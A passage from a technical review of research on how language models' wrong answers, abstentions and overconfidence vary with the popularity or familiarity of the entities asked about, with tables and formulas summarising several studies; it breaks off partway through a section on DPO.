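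Fine-tuning can change a model's willingness to answer much more than a prompt does. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to decline when they were unsure. For each training question, they averaged the log-probabilities the model gave the tokens of its own answer. They fine-tuned the model to say "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer to the rest. The method used no information about which answers were correct.

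After the training, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 38% of 700 test questions, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 45% to 16%. It therefore answered about 6% of all questions incorrectly and about 32% correctly, compared with up to 55% correctly before the training. The error rate per attempt was higher for rare entities, at 89% in the worst quarter of the popularity range and 32% in the best. The training handled rare entities by making the model decline, but Asaria and colleagues did not report which quarter had the most wrong answers per question afterwards.

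Training a model to decline questions about unfamiliar names may also make it decline questions about familiar ones. Jung and Gonen found that models that often decline questions about invented things also tend to decline relatively often about real ones. General caution reduces wrong answers in every popularity band, while caution limited to unfamiliar names reduces them only in the least popular bands, which makes a peak in the middle more likely.

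### How far models differ in caution

*Head-to-Tail* invited the models to say "unsure". In PreciseWikiQA, the Wikipedia task in HalluLens, the models were given only the question, but they still differed greatly in how often they declined. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 questions, 500 for each of ten difficulty grades.

About 27% of the answers Llama 3.1 405B attempted were wrong, and this rate stayed fairly constant across the ten grades. The model answered a larger share of questions correctly when topics were better connected, so it must have attempted more of those questions and also gotten more of them wrong. GPT-4 likewise gave more wrong answers per question about better-connected topics on *Head-to-Tail*.

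GPT-4o answered about 96% of all questions and was less accurate on obscure topics, so it gave more wrong answers per question there. Claude 3 Sonnet declined more often in the hardest grade but also tended to be wrong more often when it answered, so its errors per question could rise or fall towards that grade.

A developer can substantially change how often a model declines to answer from one version to the next. Llama 3.1 70B declined 52% of the questions, while Llama 3.3 70B declined 20%. The newer model got 40% of all questions right instead of 30%, but its wrong answers rose from about 18% of all questions to 40%, so more than two thirds of the extra attempts were wrong.

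Newer models also vary widely in how often they decline. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on entities drawn at random from Wikidata. Each question asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The share of questions each model declined ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for GPT-OSS 20B. Even models from the same company differed greatly, with GPT-5 declining 10% and GPT-5 mini 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 declined 37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2%.

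The benchmark first checks whether an answer matches a basic description of the entity. GPT-4.1 failed this check in 11% of the answers it gave and GPT-5 mini in 8%. The gap is much wider as a share of all questions, about 11% against 4%, because GPT-5 mini declined half of them. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a matching description for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama declined 31% and described the wrong thing in 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and described the wrong thing in 59%.

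Answers that pass the check on a person's basic description can still contain false details. The failure rate on this check fell from an average of 55% in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% in the commercial models, but the rate of false details fell much less. GPT-5 failed the check in 8% of its answers, but got 24% of the requested facts wrong in those that passed. As models improve, many names may therefore move from unfamiliar to moderately familiar, where the model can identify the person but not recall the details.

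### How broad bands can hide a peak

A test with only three popularity bands can miss a peak in wrong answers. In the first worked example, the model gave wrong answers to 9.5% of questions about unseen names, 42% about moderately familiar ones and 9.8% about famous ones. Suppose a researcher can't observe familiarity, so sorts the names by popularity instead, and each band contains the following mixture of the three groups.

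| Popularity band | Unseen | Moderately familiar | Famous | Average wrong per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Torso | 0% | 15% | 85% | 14.6% |
| Tail | 80% | 20% | 0% | 16.0% |

Judging by the averages, the error rate rises gently towards the tail. The group with a 42% error rate doesn't show up in them because it is a minority in both bands that contain it. The film tail in *Head-to-Tail* could easily be a similar mixture of groups with different error rates.

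The head can also be too broad a band. GPT-4's wrong answers on *Head-to-Tail* rise from 15.9% in the tail to 23.3% in the head, but the rate is 21.4% for the most popular tenth of the head questions. The rate may therefore fall near the very top, although a drop of two points on about 600 questions could be chance.

A test that leaves out unseen entities may miss the less familiar side of the peak in wrong answers, because even its least popular band may already be at the peak or on the more familiar side. Neither *Head-to-Tail* nor PreciseWikiQA has a group of entities that is certain to be unseen. Tests with invented names have one, but most of them use different questions from the popularity tests, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

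### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to report wrong answers per question for models released in 2026 in separate popularity bands, from unseen names to famous ones. Robertson and colleagues used popularity to adjust scores for difficulty but did not compare error rates between bands. Zhong and colleagues did not let models decline in their authorship test, and they left for future work how many errors about obscure papers would become abstentions if models could decline.

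The closest recent evidence comes from a small experiment in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which compared invented artworks and research papers with real but obscure ones. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Each group had 50 questions written from the same templates, such as who wrote a paper or how large an artwork was.

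The models, which included versions of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, declined to answer more often on the invented items and did worse on the real ones. Fan and colleagues call the real items a "dangerous middle zone". They suggest that these items leave some trace in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right, while invented items leave none.

This is the increase in errors expected on the left side of a peak, and it appeared in models much newer than GPT-4. The experiment can't show the fall on the right side because it had no famous artworks or papers. The invented titles might have sounded less authentic than the real ones, which would make them easier to reject. Some questions asked for details such as a paper's DOI, a long identifying code that a model might not recall even for a well-known paper.

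In a related task, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked newer models to name the author of a text and, separately, to rate how familiar each author was. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated very familiar, 20% of those by writers it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown writers.

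The prompt asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure, so the task is close to a forced-answer test. If Opus named someone for every story by a moderately familiar writer, it got 80% of them wrong. In that case, its errors per question would peak for moderately familiar writers only if it declined to name anyone for more than a fifth of the stories by unknown writers.

Reasoning before answering may reduce errors most for moderately familiar entities. Desai and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify Reddit users from their comments. Raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% for users it rated a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% for very familiar ones. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 declined more often when it reasoned first, especially about the real but obscure items. The DeepSeek models showed the opposite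 trend, so reasoning does not reliably make a model more cautious.

Results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that a recent model would make more errors about popular facts than rare ones only if it guessed much more often when it couldn't recall the popular ones. The share of questions a model gets wrong is roughly the share of facts it can't recall multiplied by the share of those it answers anyway. By Calderon and colleagues' strict test, Gemini could not directly recall about 40% of facts from the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 16% from the most viewed fifth. To make more errors about the popular facts, it would have to guess more than about two and a half times as often when it can't recall a popular fact as when it can't recall a rare one.

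GPT-4 came fairly close to that ratio on *Head-to-Tail*. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave wrong answers to 39% in the head and 20% in the tail, and declined the rest. This twofold difference led to more wrong answers in the head because GPT-4 failed on most head questions too. Gemini recalls popular facts much better, so with the same difference it would give more wrong answers about rare facts.

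## How a familiar entity supplies a wrong answer

A model that attempts a question it can't answer from memory still has to produce some name, date or title. When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's famous paper, it probably did not pick the paper at random, since the paper is in Karpathy's field and writing about the history of AI often mentions both. Other wrong answers have little to do with the entity in the question. If asked to name the father of a completely unfamiliar person, a model may give a common name that it would give for almost any other unfamiliar person.

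*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of error. An association-driven error comes from something the model has learned about the subject. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears so often with Chicago that a model may output Chicago as his birthplace. A detached error does not depend on any such association. In the paper's example, a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland.

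### Blocking the path from the name to the answer

Cheang and colleagues gave two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The missing information was always a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Obama example illustrates the idea but did not come from the test. Because both models were base models, this was in effect a test of forced recall. Llama completed 29% of the sentences correctly and Mistral 27%.

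To sort the wrong answers, the researchers relied on the fact that attention carries information about a person from the name to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. They blocked attention to the name and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before (*P*) and after (*Q*). They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

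KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In bits, the result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if *P* and *Q* have no possible token in common. If blocking lowered the probability of Chicago from 80% to 20% and raised that of Honolulu from 20% to 80%, the result would be 0.28.

A wrong answer counted as association-driven if its divergence was above the average for the model's correct answers, and as detached otherwise. By this test, 16% of Llama's errors (1,406 of 8,787) were association-driven.

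This threshold is demanding because many correct answers presumably fall below the average for correct answers, and a wrong answer that depends on the name to the same moderate degree counts as detached. The test also shows only that the name influenced the answer, not that the name and the wrong answer appeared together in the training text.

Measurements that did not involve blocking attention also support the distinction. In Llama, internal activity at the name was about as strong for association-driven errors as for correct answers, but about 5% weaker for detached errors in the middle layers. By layer 25, the average similarity between the model's states at the end of the sentence had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and association-driven errors, but only to about 0.5 for detached errors. This suggests that detached errors depend more on the wording of the question, which is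 the same for everyone, than on the person.

### How the mix of errors changes with popularity

Cheang and colleagues also divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows the results for Llama. The figures for the middle group are estimated from the totals, assuming the three groups are equal in size.

| Popularity of the person | Correct | Association-driven errors | Detached errors | Association-driven share of all errors |
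|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Middle (estimate) | 29% | 19% | 52% | 27% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Total errors fall from 95% to 48%, as expected when a model must answer. Association-driven errors are much more common in the high group than in the low group, because a model can make them only about people it has learned something about.

As a share of all answers, these errors probably peak in the middle group. They make up 11.4% of answers across all three groups. If the low group holds at least a quarter of the questions, the other two must average nearly 15% or more to produce that overall rate. The high group is at 14%, so the middle group would have to be higher. As a share of errors, the estimate instead rises steeply and then levels off.

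The ratio of association-driven errors to correct answers gives a clearer result because it doesn't depend on group size. There is about one association-driven error for every five correct answers in the low group, and one for every 3.7 in the high group. Overall there is one for every 2.5, so the middle group must have more of these errors per correct answer than either of the other groups.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

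That ratio matters because association-driven errors are hard to tell from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues tried to detect each kind of error with several signals, including classifiers trained on the models' internal states. The table gives the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Llama, association-driven | Llama, detached | Mistral, association-driven | Mistral, detached |
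|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Internal state at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal detects detached errors fairly well, but none reliably detects association-driven errors, and the probability of the answer detects them no better than chance. This contrast is partly a result of how the errors were sorted, since association-driven errors are defined as those that depend on the name about as much as correct answers do.

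The page-view result is a reason to be cautious about the 19% estimate for the middle group. A score of 0.48 means the people in Llama's association-driven errors were about as popular as the people in its correct answers. If these errors were heavily concentrated in the middle group, the people in them would normally be somewhat less popular than those in the correct answers.

Training a model to decline runs into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced detached errors and to keep its original answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to detached errors but only 28% of those that had led to association-driven ones, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. A separate copy trained to decline questions that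 had led to association-driven errors did little better, declining 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of those that had led to detached errors.

These refusal rates suggest how wrong answers could become most common in the middle popularity group. If the rates for the copy trained on detached errors applied equally in all three groups, the share of questions with wrong answers would fall from 95% to about 18% in the low group (0.18 × 94% + 0.72 × 1%), from an estimated 71% to about 23% in the middle group, and from 48% to about 16% in the high group. The middle group would then replace the low group as the one with the most wrong answers, because the training removes most detached errors and leaves most association-driven ones. The refusal rates are imprecise because they come from only 200 test questions of each kind, but the middle group would still be highest if either rate were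 off by five points.

### Training models on fictional people

Popular people differ from obscure ones in many ways besides exposure, so these comparisons can't establish that exposure to an association causes the error. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied the exposure directly in *When the Wrong Key Wins*.

On one account, a question activates several learned associations, which then compete. In one example, a model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart fit the description of a musician on the Warner Bros. label who was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. One possible reason is that the training text links Clapton to the label much more strongly, even though both men were on it.

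If *k<sub>r</sub>* is the association that leads to the right answer and *k<sub>w</sub>* the one that leads to the wrong answer, the odds of a right answer to question *x* follow

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \times \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

Here π is how common each association is in the training text, and the last fraction compares how strongly the wording of the question is tied to each. The formula assumes that the model can produce either answer once the corresponding association wins, and that the rest of the prompt doesn't favour either association.

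To test the role of π, Tong and colleagues created 50 mirrored pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in one. The researchers then trained three existing models further on text about these people. They used a "dose" between 0 and 1 to set the relative exposure of one shared fact for one person in the pair, and reversed the assignment for the other.

After training, they measured the model's preference for one person's name over the other's as the difference in average log-probability per token. They did this with prompts built on each of the two competing facts, then subtracted one score from the other. If uneven exposure has no effect, the result should be close to zero. The table shows averages over three training runs.

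| Model | Dose 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

In all three models, the preference grew with every increase in dose, but the size of the effect varied widely. Assuming natural logarithms, Ministral's 0.564 means the relative probability of the two names, per token, was about 1.8 times as high with one fact as with the other. For Llama, the factor was only about 1.07. Prior fame can't explain the trend, because the people were fictional and the assignments were mirrored.

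This is the most direct causal evidence that exposure to an association pulls answers towards it, but it covers only one step towards a confident error. The researchers trained only the last four blocks of each model, so the earlier layers, where a model assembles information about a name, did not change. They varied exposure to one fact about a person, not the person's overall familiarity. They measured a preference between two supplied names, which can shift without changing the answer. The experiment does not show how often a model would answer wrongly, or whether it would decline to answer if given the option.

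*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that errors persist even when the training text contains only true statements, because dominant knowledge can obscure less prominent knowledge. It proposes that the error rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of the dominant knowledge's relative popularity, so each doubling of that ratio would add the same number of percentage points. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, likewise attribute errors to false associations that are more frequent than the faithful ones.

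### Fame or a specific link

A simpler explanation is that models favour famous names. Ni and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to be better known than the right ones, or more closely associated with the subject. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a more famous director, either because of that director's fame or because of their association with the film.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared the two explanations using questions about scientists. They removed the names from Wikipedia-linked profiles and paired scientists whose remaining details were very similar. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. The models being tested were given both names and the description and had to choose the matching scientist. In an illustration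 of the format, the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. A model that relies on the familiar link between Einstein and relativity and overlooks the "not" will choose Einstein.

Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the error rate ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat. When the researchers put both profiles in the prompt, no combination had an error rate above 3.4%, and six made no errors. The models could therefore compare the candidates when given the facts.

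In many cases the models could also recall the deciding facts, which Hu and colleagues asked about separately for each candidate. At its low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These cases made up 61% of its errors. It answered both questions wrongly in only about 1% of its errors. Competition from a stronger association may also explain why the models that Calderon and colleagues studied failed to recall some of the facts they had stored.

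Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions. In all eight combinations, the error rate was lower on those questions, whereas it should be higher if fame caused the errors. The table gives three of the combinations.

| Model and setting | Error rate, wrong candidate more famous | Error rate, other questions |
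|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 34.7% | 41.3% |

Errors were also less common when at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 5.1% on these questions and 10.9% on the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from links between a scientist and a particular award, institution, role or field, rather than from a general preference for famous names.

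The design of the questions also helps explain the lower error rate. To rule out the wrong candidate, a model has to recall a fact about that person, which is more likely if the person is famous. Fame could therefore bias a model toward a name and also make that name easier to exclude. The comparison can't separate these two effects because it covers all the questions, including those where a model couldn't recall the deciding fact. It shows that fame alone doesn't explain the errors, but fame could still contribute to them.

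Tong and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Hu's, looked for the specific links in the same set of questions. They replaced the model's internal representation of one keyword in a question, such as an award, with an average one. This changed the model's preference between the candidates by an average of 0.45 where it had answered wrongly and 0.50 where it had answered correctly. They also asked the model to describe each scientist. Although the keyword was compatible with both candidates, it came up more often for one than for the other, by 34 percentage points for wrong answers and 32 for correct ones.

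Strong links are therefore as common behind correct answers as behind wrong ones. In the questions that models got wrong, 19.3% of keyword pairs favoured opposite candidates, compared with 13.7% in the questions they got right. This fits the idea that errors depend on the balance between associations, though the difference is modest. Neither team could count how often the links occurred in the commercial models' training text or tested whether the models would decline to answer.

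In the Llama test, total errors also fell with popularity, and only association-driven errors became more common. This rise need not conflict with the scientist results, because Hu and colleagues counted all wrong choices together. They also varied the fame of a candidate answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues varied the fame of the person in the question.

The formula for competing associations also gives a reason fame alone might matter little. Suppose the training text links a minor politician to the city where they work 30 times and to their birthplace twice. For a famous politician, the counts are 30,000 and 2,000. The ratio is 15 to 1 in both cases, so if the question is worded the same way, the formula gives both politicians the same odds of a wrong birthplace.

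However, the formula assumes that the model can recall both facts. In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, even ten or so documents mentioning both subject and answer were usually not enough, so two mentions will rarely be. The minor politician's birthplace then can't compete with the other city, which the model may be able to recall from 30 mentions. With 2,000 mentions, the famous politician's birthplace can compete, and a question about birth favours it. On this account, errors caused by association peak at moderate familiarity because a model learns the most common link to a person before it learns the rarer facts. Researchers could test this by varying how often invented people appear in the training data while keeping the ratio between mentions of their facts fixed.

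## How confident the wrong answers are in each popularity band

Two of the four versions of the claim are about confidence rather than the number of errors. The first is that wrong answers about moderately familiar entities have the highest confidence. The second is that confidence exceeds accuracy by the most for these entities. The first can be true of a model even if the second is not.

Let *r* be the share of attempts that are right in a popularity band, and let *c<sub>R</sub>* and *c<sub>W</sub>* be the average confidence in right and wrong answers. Average confidence is then *r c<sub>R</sub>* + (1 − *r*)*c<sub>W</sub>*, and subtracting *r* gives the overconfidence gap:

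$$\text{gap} = (1-r)\,c_W - r\,(1-c_R)$$

The first term comes from the wrong answers, and the second subtracts any lack of confidence in the right ones. If models were equally confident in their wrong answers in every band, the gap would usually be widest for the least familiar entities, because models get nearly all of those questions wrong.

Suppose a model's answers about unseen names are all wrong and have an average confidence of 0.4. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy is then 0.40. Suppose also that half its answers about moderately familiar names are right, and that those right answers have an average confidence of 0.9. If its wrong answers about these names have an average confidence of 0.8, that is twice the figure for unseen names, but the gap is only 0.35. The wrong answers would need an average confidence above 0.9 to make the gap wider than it is for unseen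 names.

### Whether errors about familiar subjects are more confident

Ni and colleagues compared confidence with popularity among wrong answers. They asked ChatGPT, Llama 3 8B and four Qwen models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured confidence by the average token probability.

For each wrong answer, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. They measured the popularity of the subject and the answer by how many language editions cover each. They then calculated how confidence varied with each of these three counts while holding the other two constant. The table gives the average rank correlation, with the range across models in brackets.

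| Question | Co-occurrence of subject and answer | Popularity of the answer | Popularity of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed the film? | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.50) | 0.19 (−0.11 to 0.31) | 0.05 (0.05 to 0.06) |
| Who performed the song? | 0.33 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.11) |
| Where was the player born? | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.10) | 0.16 (0.16 to 0.17) |

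For films and songs, models were usually more confident in a wrong answer when it often appeared alongside the subject, which fits the account of association-driven errors. The subject's popularity made little difference to their confidence. On film questions, the confidence of all four Qwen models followed the answer's popularity more closely than how often the answer appeared with the film.

Basketball was the exception, with the player's popularity the best predictor of confidence, though still a weak one. Players and cities so rarely appear in the same article that the counts of shared articles hardly differ. The basketball results cover only three models because the three Qwen2.5 models got just 4% to 8% of these questions right.

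Co-occurrence can explain only part of the confidence in wrong answers, because for most of the open models, the typical wrong director or performer never appeared in the same Wikipedia article as the film or song.

The low correlations for subjects probably understate the effect of familiarity. A famous film appears in more articles, alongside more people, so holding co-occurrence constant removes part of the effect of fame. A rank correlation also measures only a consistent rise or fall, so it could be close to zero even if confidence rose towards moderately familiar films and fell again for famous ones.

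*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the popularity range the most confident errors occur. The researchers asked five pairs of open models roughly 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each pair consisted of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which developers train further to act as an assistant. The researchers counted an error as highly confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95, so a four-token name could qualify with a total probability of only 0.81.

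On PopQA, these near-certain errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. That range covers most of PopQA. In one sample of 499 of its questions, only 45 concerned subjects with 10,000 views or more. The result therefore shows that near-certain errors are less common for the most popular subjects, but not that moderately familiar subjects differ from rare ones. The test included no invented names.

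The rate of near-certain errors depends on both how often a model is wrong and how confident it is when wrong. Counts for each dataset help separate the two. In all five instruction-tuned models with such counts, a larger share of wrong answers was near-certain on PopQA (7% to 15%) than on TriviaQA (4% to 12%). PopQA covers more obscure subjects on the whole, so this comparison doesn't suggest that errors become more confident as subjects become more familiar. But the datasets also differ in style, and some PopQA questions ask for things like occupations, which have common, easily predicted answers.

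Huang and colleagues also took 500 wrong answers that each of two instruction-tuned models gave with near certainty, and checked where the true answer's first token ranked among all the tokens the model could have started with. On TriviaQA, the median rank was 6 for Mistral 7B and 5 for Qwen3 8B. On PopQA, it was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen3.

The right answer often ranked close behind the wrong one when the fact was well known, but usually ranked far lower when it was obscure. The model was still nearly certain of its wrong answers about obscure facts, so a near-certain error doesn't require the right answer to be a close second. These figures compare two datasets, not popularity bands, and both datasets mix well-known and obscure subjects.

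### Consistent answers about popular and rare subjects

In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) divided 499 PopQA questions into 45 about popular subjects (at least 10,000 page views a month), 339 about a middle group, and 115 about rare subjects (at most 100 views). Chauhan tested three models and measured both the agreement between repeated answers and confidence based on token probabilities. For each measure, Chauhan set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

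Chauhan calls responses that are high on both measures "entrenched", because the model confidently gives the same answer every time, and calls those that are low on both "confabulation".

| Model | Popular subjects, entrenched | Rare subjects, entrenched | Rare subjects, confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 30% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 31% | 38% |

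Chauhan takes these results to support the prediction that errors about popular subjects tend to be entrenched and errors about rare ones tend to vary. But the percentages cover all responses, including right answers. Models know more about popular subjects, and the thresholds were chosen so that right answers would fall above them, so many of the entrenched responses about popular subjects are presumably correct. For example, if GPT-4o got 36 of the 45 popular questions right, entrenched errors could make up at most 20% of its responses to those questions, not 67%.

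The popular group is also very small. It differed clearly from the middle group only for Llama. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The results for rare subjects suggest that the type of question can also lead to confident errors. Chauhan notes that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation sometimes settles on a common answer, such as "politician", and repeats it confidently. The model needs no familiarity with the person to do this.

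### Where confidence exceeds accuracy by the most

Of Ni and colleagues' three sets of questions, the one about films has the most popular subjects and the one about basketball players has the least popular. ChatGPT's confidence fell as the subjects became less popular, but its accuracy fell much more.

| Question | ChatGPT's average confidence | ChatGPT's accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
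| Who directed the film? | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Who performed the song? | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Where was the player born? | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The other five models also had their narrowest gap on films and their widest on birthplaces. The gap widened mainly because the models were wrong more often, since their confidence in wrong answers hardly changed. In a related test, that confidence averaged 0.78 for films, 0.78 for songs and 0.74 for birthplaces. For that test, the researchers balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers wherever a model's accuracy was below 25% or above 75%. However, the kind of fact changes along with popularity here, and a player's birthplace is probably harder to recall than a film's director, regardless of how famous the player or film is.

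The researchers then tried to correct the overconfidence by training a small network to predict, from the model's confidence and the popularity counts, whether an answer was right. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.356 to 0.050, and average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254.

Popularity contributed almost nothing to the fall in ECE. The same network reached 0.052 when it received only the model's confidence. Most of the measured overconfidence was therefore general inflation, which a correction could remove without information about the entities.

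Popularity data did help to tell right answers from wrong ones, as adding co-occurrence raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. Among answers with similar confidence, those that often appear alongside the subject are more likely to be right. A correction based on confidence alone would therefore tend to leave the model overconfident in answers that rarely appear with the subject and underconfident in those that often do. The ECE can hide these errors because it groups answers by confidence, so overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a group.

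### Popular answers to multiple-choice questions

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* seems to show the opposite, with the gap between confidence and accuracy widest at high popularity. The researchers gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the chosen letter as confidence. They sorted the responses into three groups by the popularity of the option the model chose. Average confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 in all three groups, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular.

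These groups are based on the popularity of the model's answer, not the popularity of the question's subject. If a model names a world-famous director for an obscure film, the answer counts as highly popular even though the model may have no information about the film. The result is evidence about which wrong answers models give confidently, but it can't show whether they are overconfident about moderately familiar subjects.

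The design of the test also explains much of the fall in accuracy. Only 4% to 10% of the correct answers, depending on the source of the questions, were popular enough to be in the top group. In some versions of the test, the researchers made every wrong option more popular than the right one, so choosing the most popular option guaranteed an error. When they made the right answer the most popular option, popular choices became more likely to be right.

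Popular wrong options did not always mislead the models more than other wrong options. Replacing randomly chosen wrong options with the most popular ones barely changed Llama 3 8B's accuracy, from 44.9% to 45.5%, and raised Gemma 2 9B's from 29.3% to 33.6%. The researchers suggest that some famous names were easy to rule out because they had little to do with the question. But a mix of one very popular wrong option and two moderately popular ones lowered accuracy by three to six points in the four models with detailed results.

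The design does not explain the finding about confidence as easily. Nearly every choice in the top group was wrong, yet average confidence was about as high as in the bottom group, where almost half were right. If models are generally more confident when they are right, they must have been more confident in their wrong choices when the option was popular. This agrees with Ni and colleagues, who found that most models' confidence on film questions correlated positively with the answer's popularity.

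### Confidence on culturally unfamiliar questions

In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,064 questions about local culture, such as regional history, customs and idioms. They collected the questions from native sources in 11 language groups. They also examined how well the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy.

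Most models in that comparison were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated confidence above 90%. Expected calibration error was 0.34 for GPT-5.2, which Chen and colleagues considered reasonably calibrated compared with the others, 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the 21 models, and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next.

These errors are large, but the way the researchers selected questions probably increased them. They tested candidate questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and flagged those the models usually got right for possible revision or replacement. Removing questions that models can answer lowers accuracy, but may not lower confidence by as much.

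The results also combine all the questions, from widely shared cultural knowledge to obscure local facts. Accuracy was lower on the hardest questions, but Chen and colleagues did not report whether confidence was lower too. Their results show that recent models can be very confident and often wrong on culturally specific questions, but not whether the problem is worst at a particular level of familiarity.

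Claude Opus 4.7 declined 39% of the questions and got 22% wrong, while GPT-5.5 declined 2% and got 43% wrong. A model that declines its lowest-confidence questions will have higher average confidence in its remaining answers, so differences in confidence between models or bands can reflect differences in how often models declined to answer.

### How post-training changes confidence

Instruction tuning and other training after pretraining make near-certain errors much more common. In Huang and colleagues' main results, the base models made between 38 and 104 near-certain errors on about 22,000 questions. Their instruction-tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

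The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting counts. For Mistral 7B, near-certain errors rise from 97 to 1,366 in one table and from 63 to 1,630 in another. The tables also conflict on whether tuning made the model more or less accurate. But both sets of counts show at least a tenfold increase for every pair of models.

Huang and colleagues also compared the published training stages of Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. The typical answer was about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length can't explain the trend.

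| Training stage | Near-certain and right, share of questions | Near-certain and wrong, share of questions | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After training on sample replies | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on preferred replies | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After training with checkable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Near-certain right answers also became more common after post-training, but near-certain wrong answers increased faster, and their share of all near-certain answers roughly tripled.

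The researchers trace part of this to direct preference optimization (DPO), the method behind the training on preferred replies. DPO shows the model pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. Let Δ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one, and let β be a positive constant. The training tries to reduce a loss *L*:

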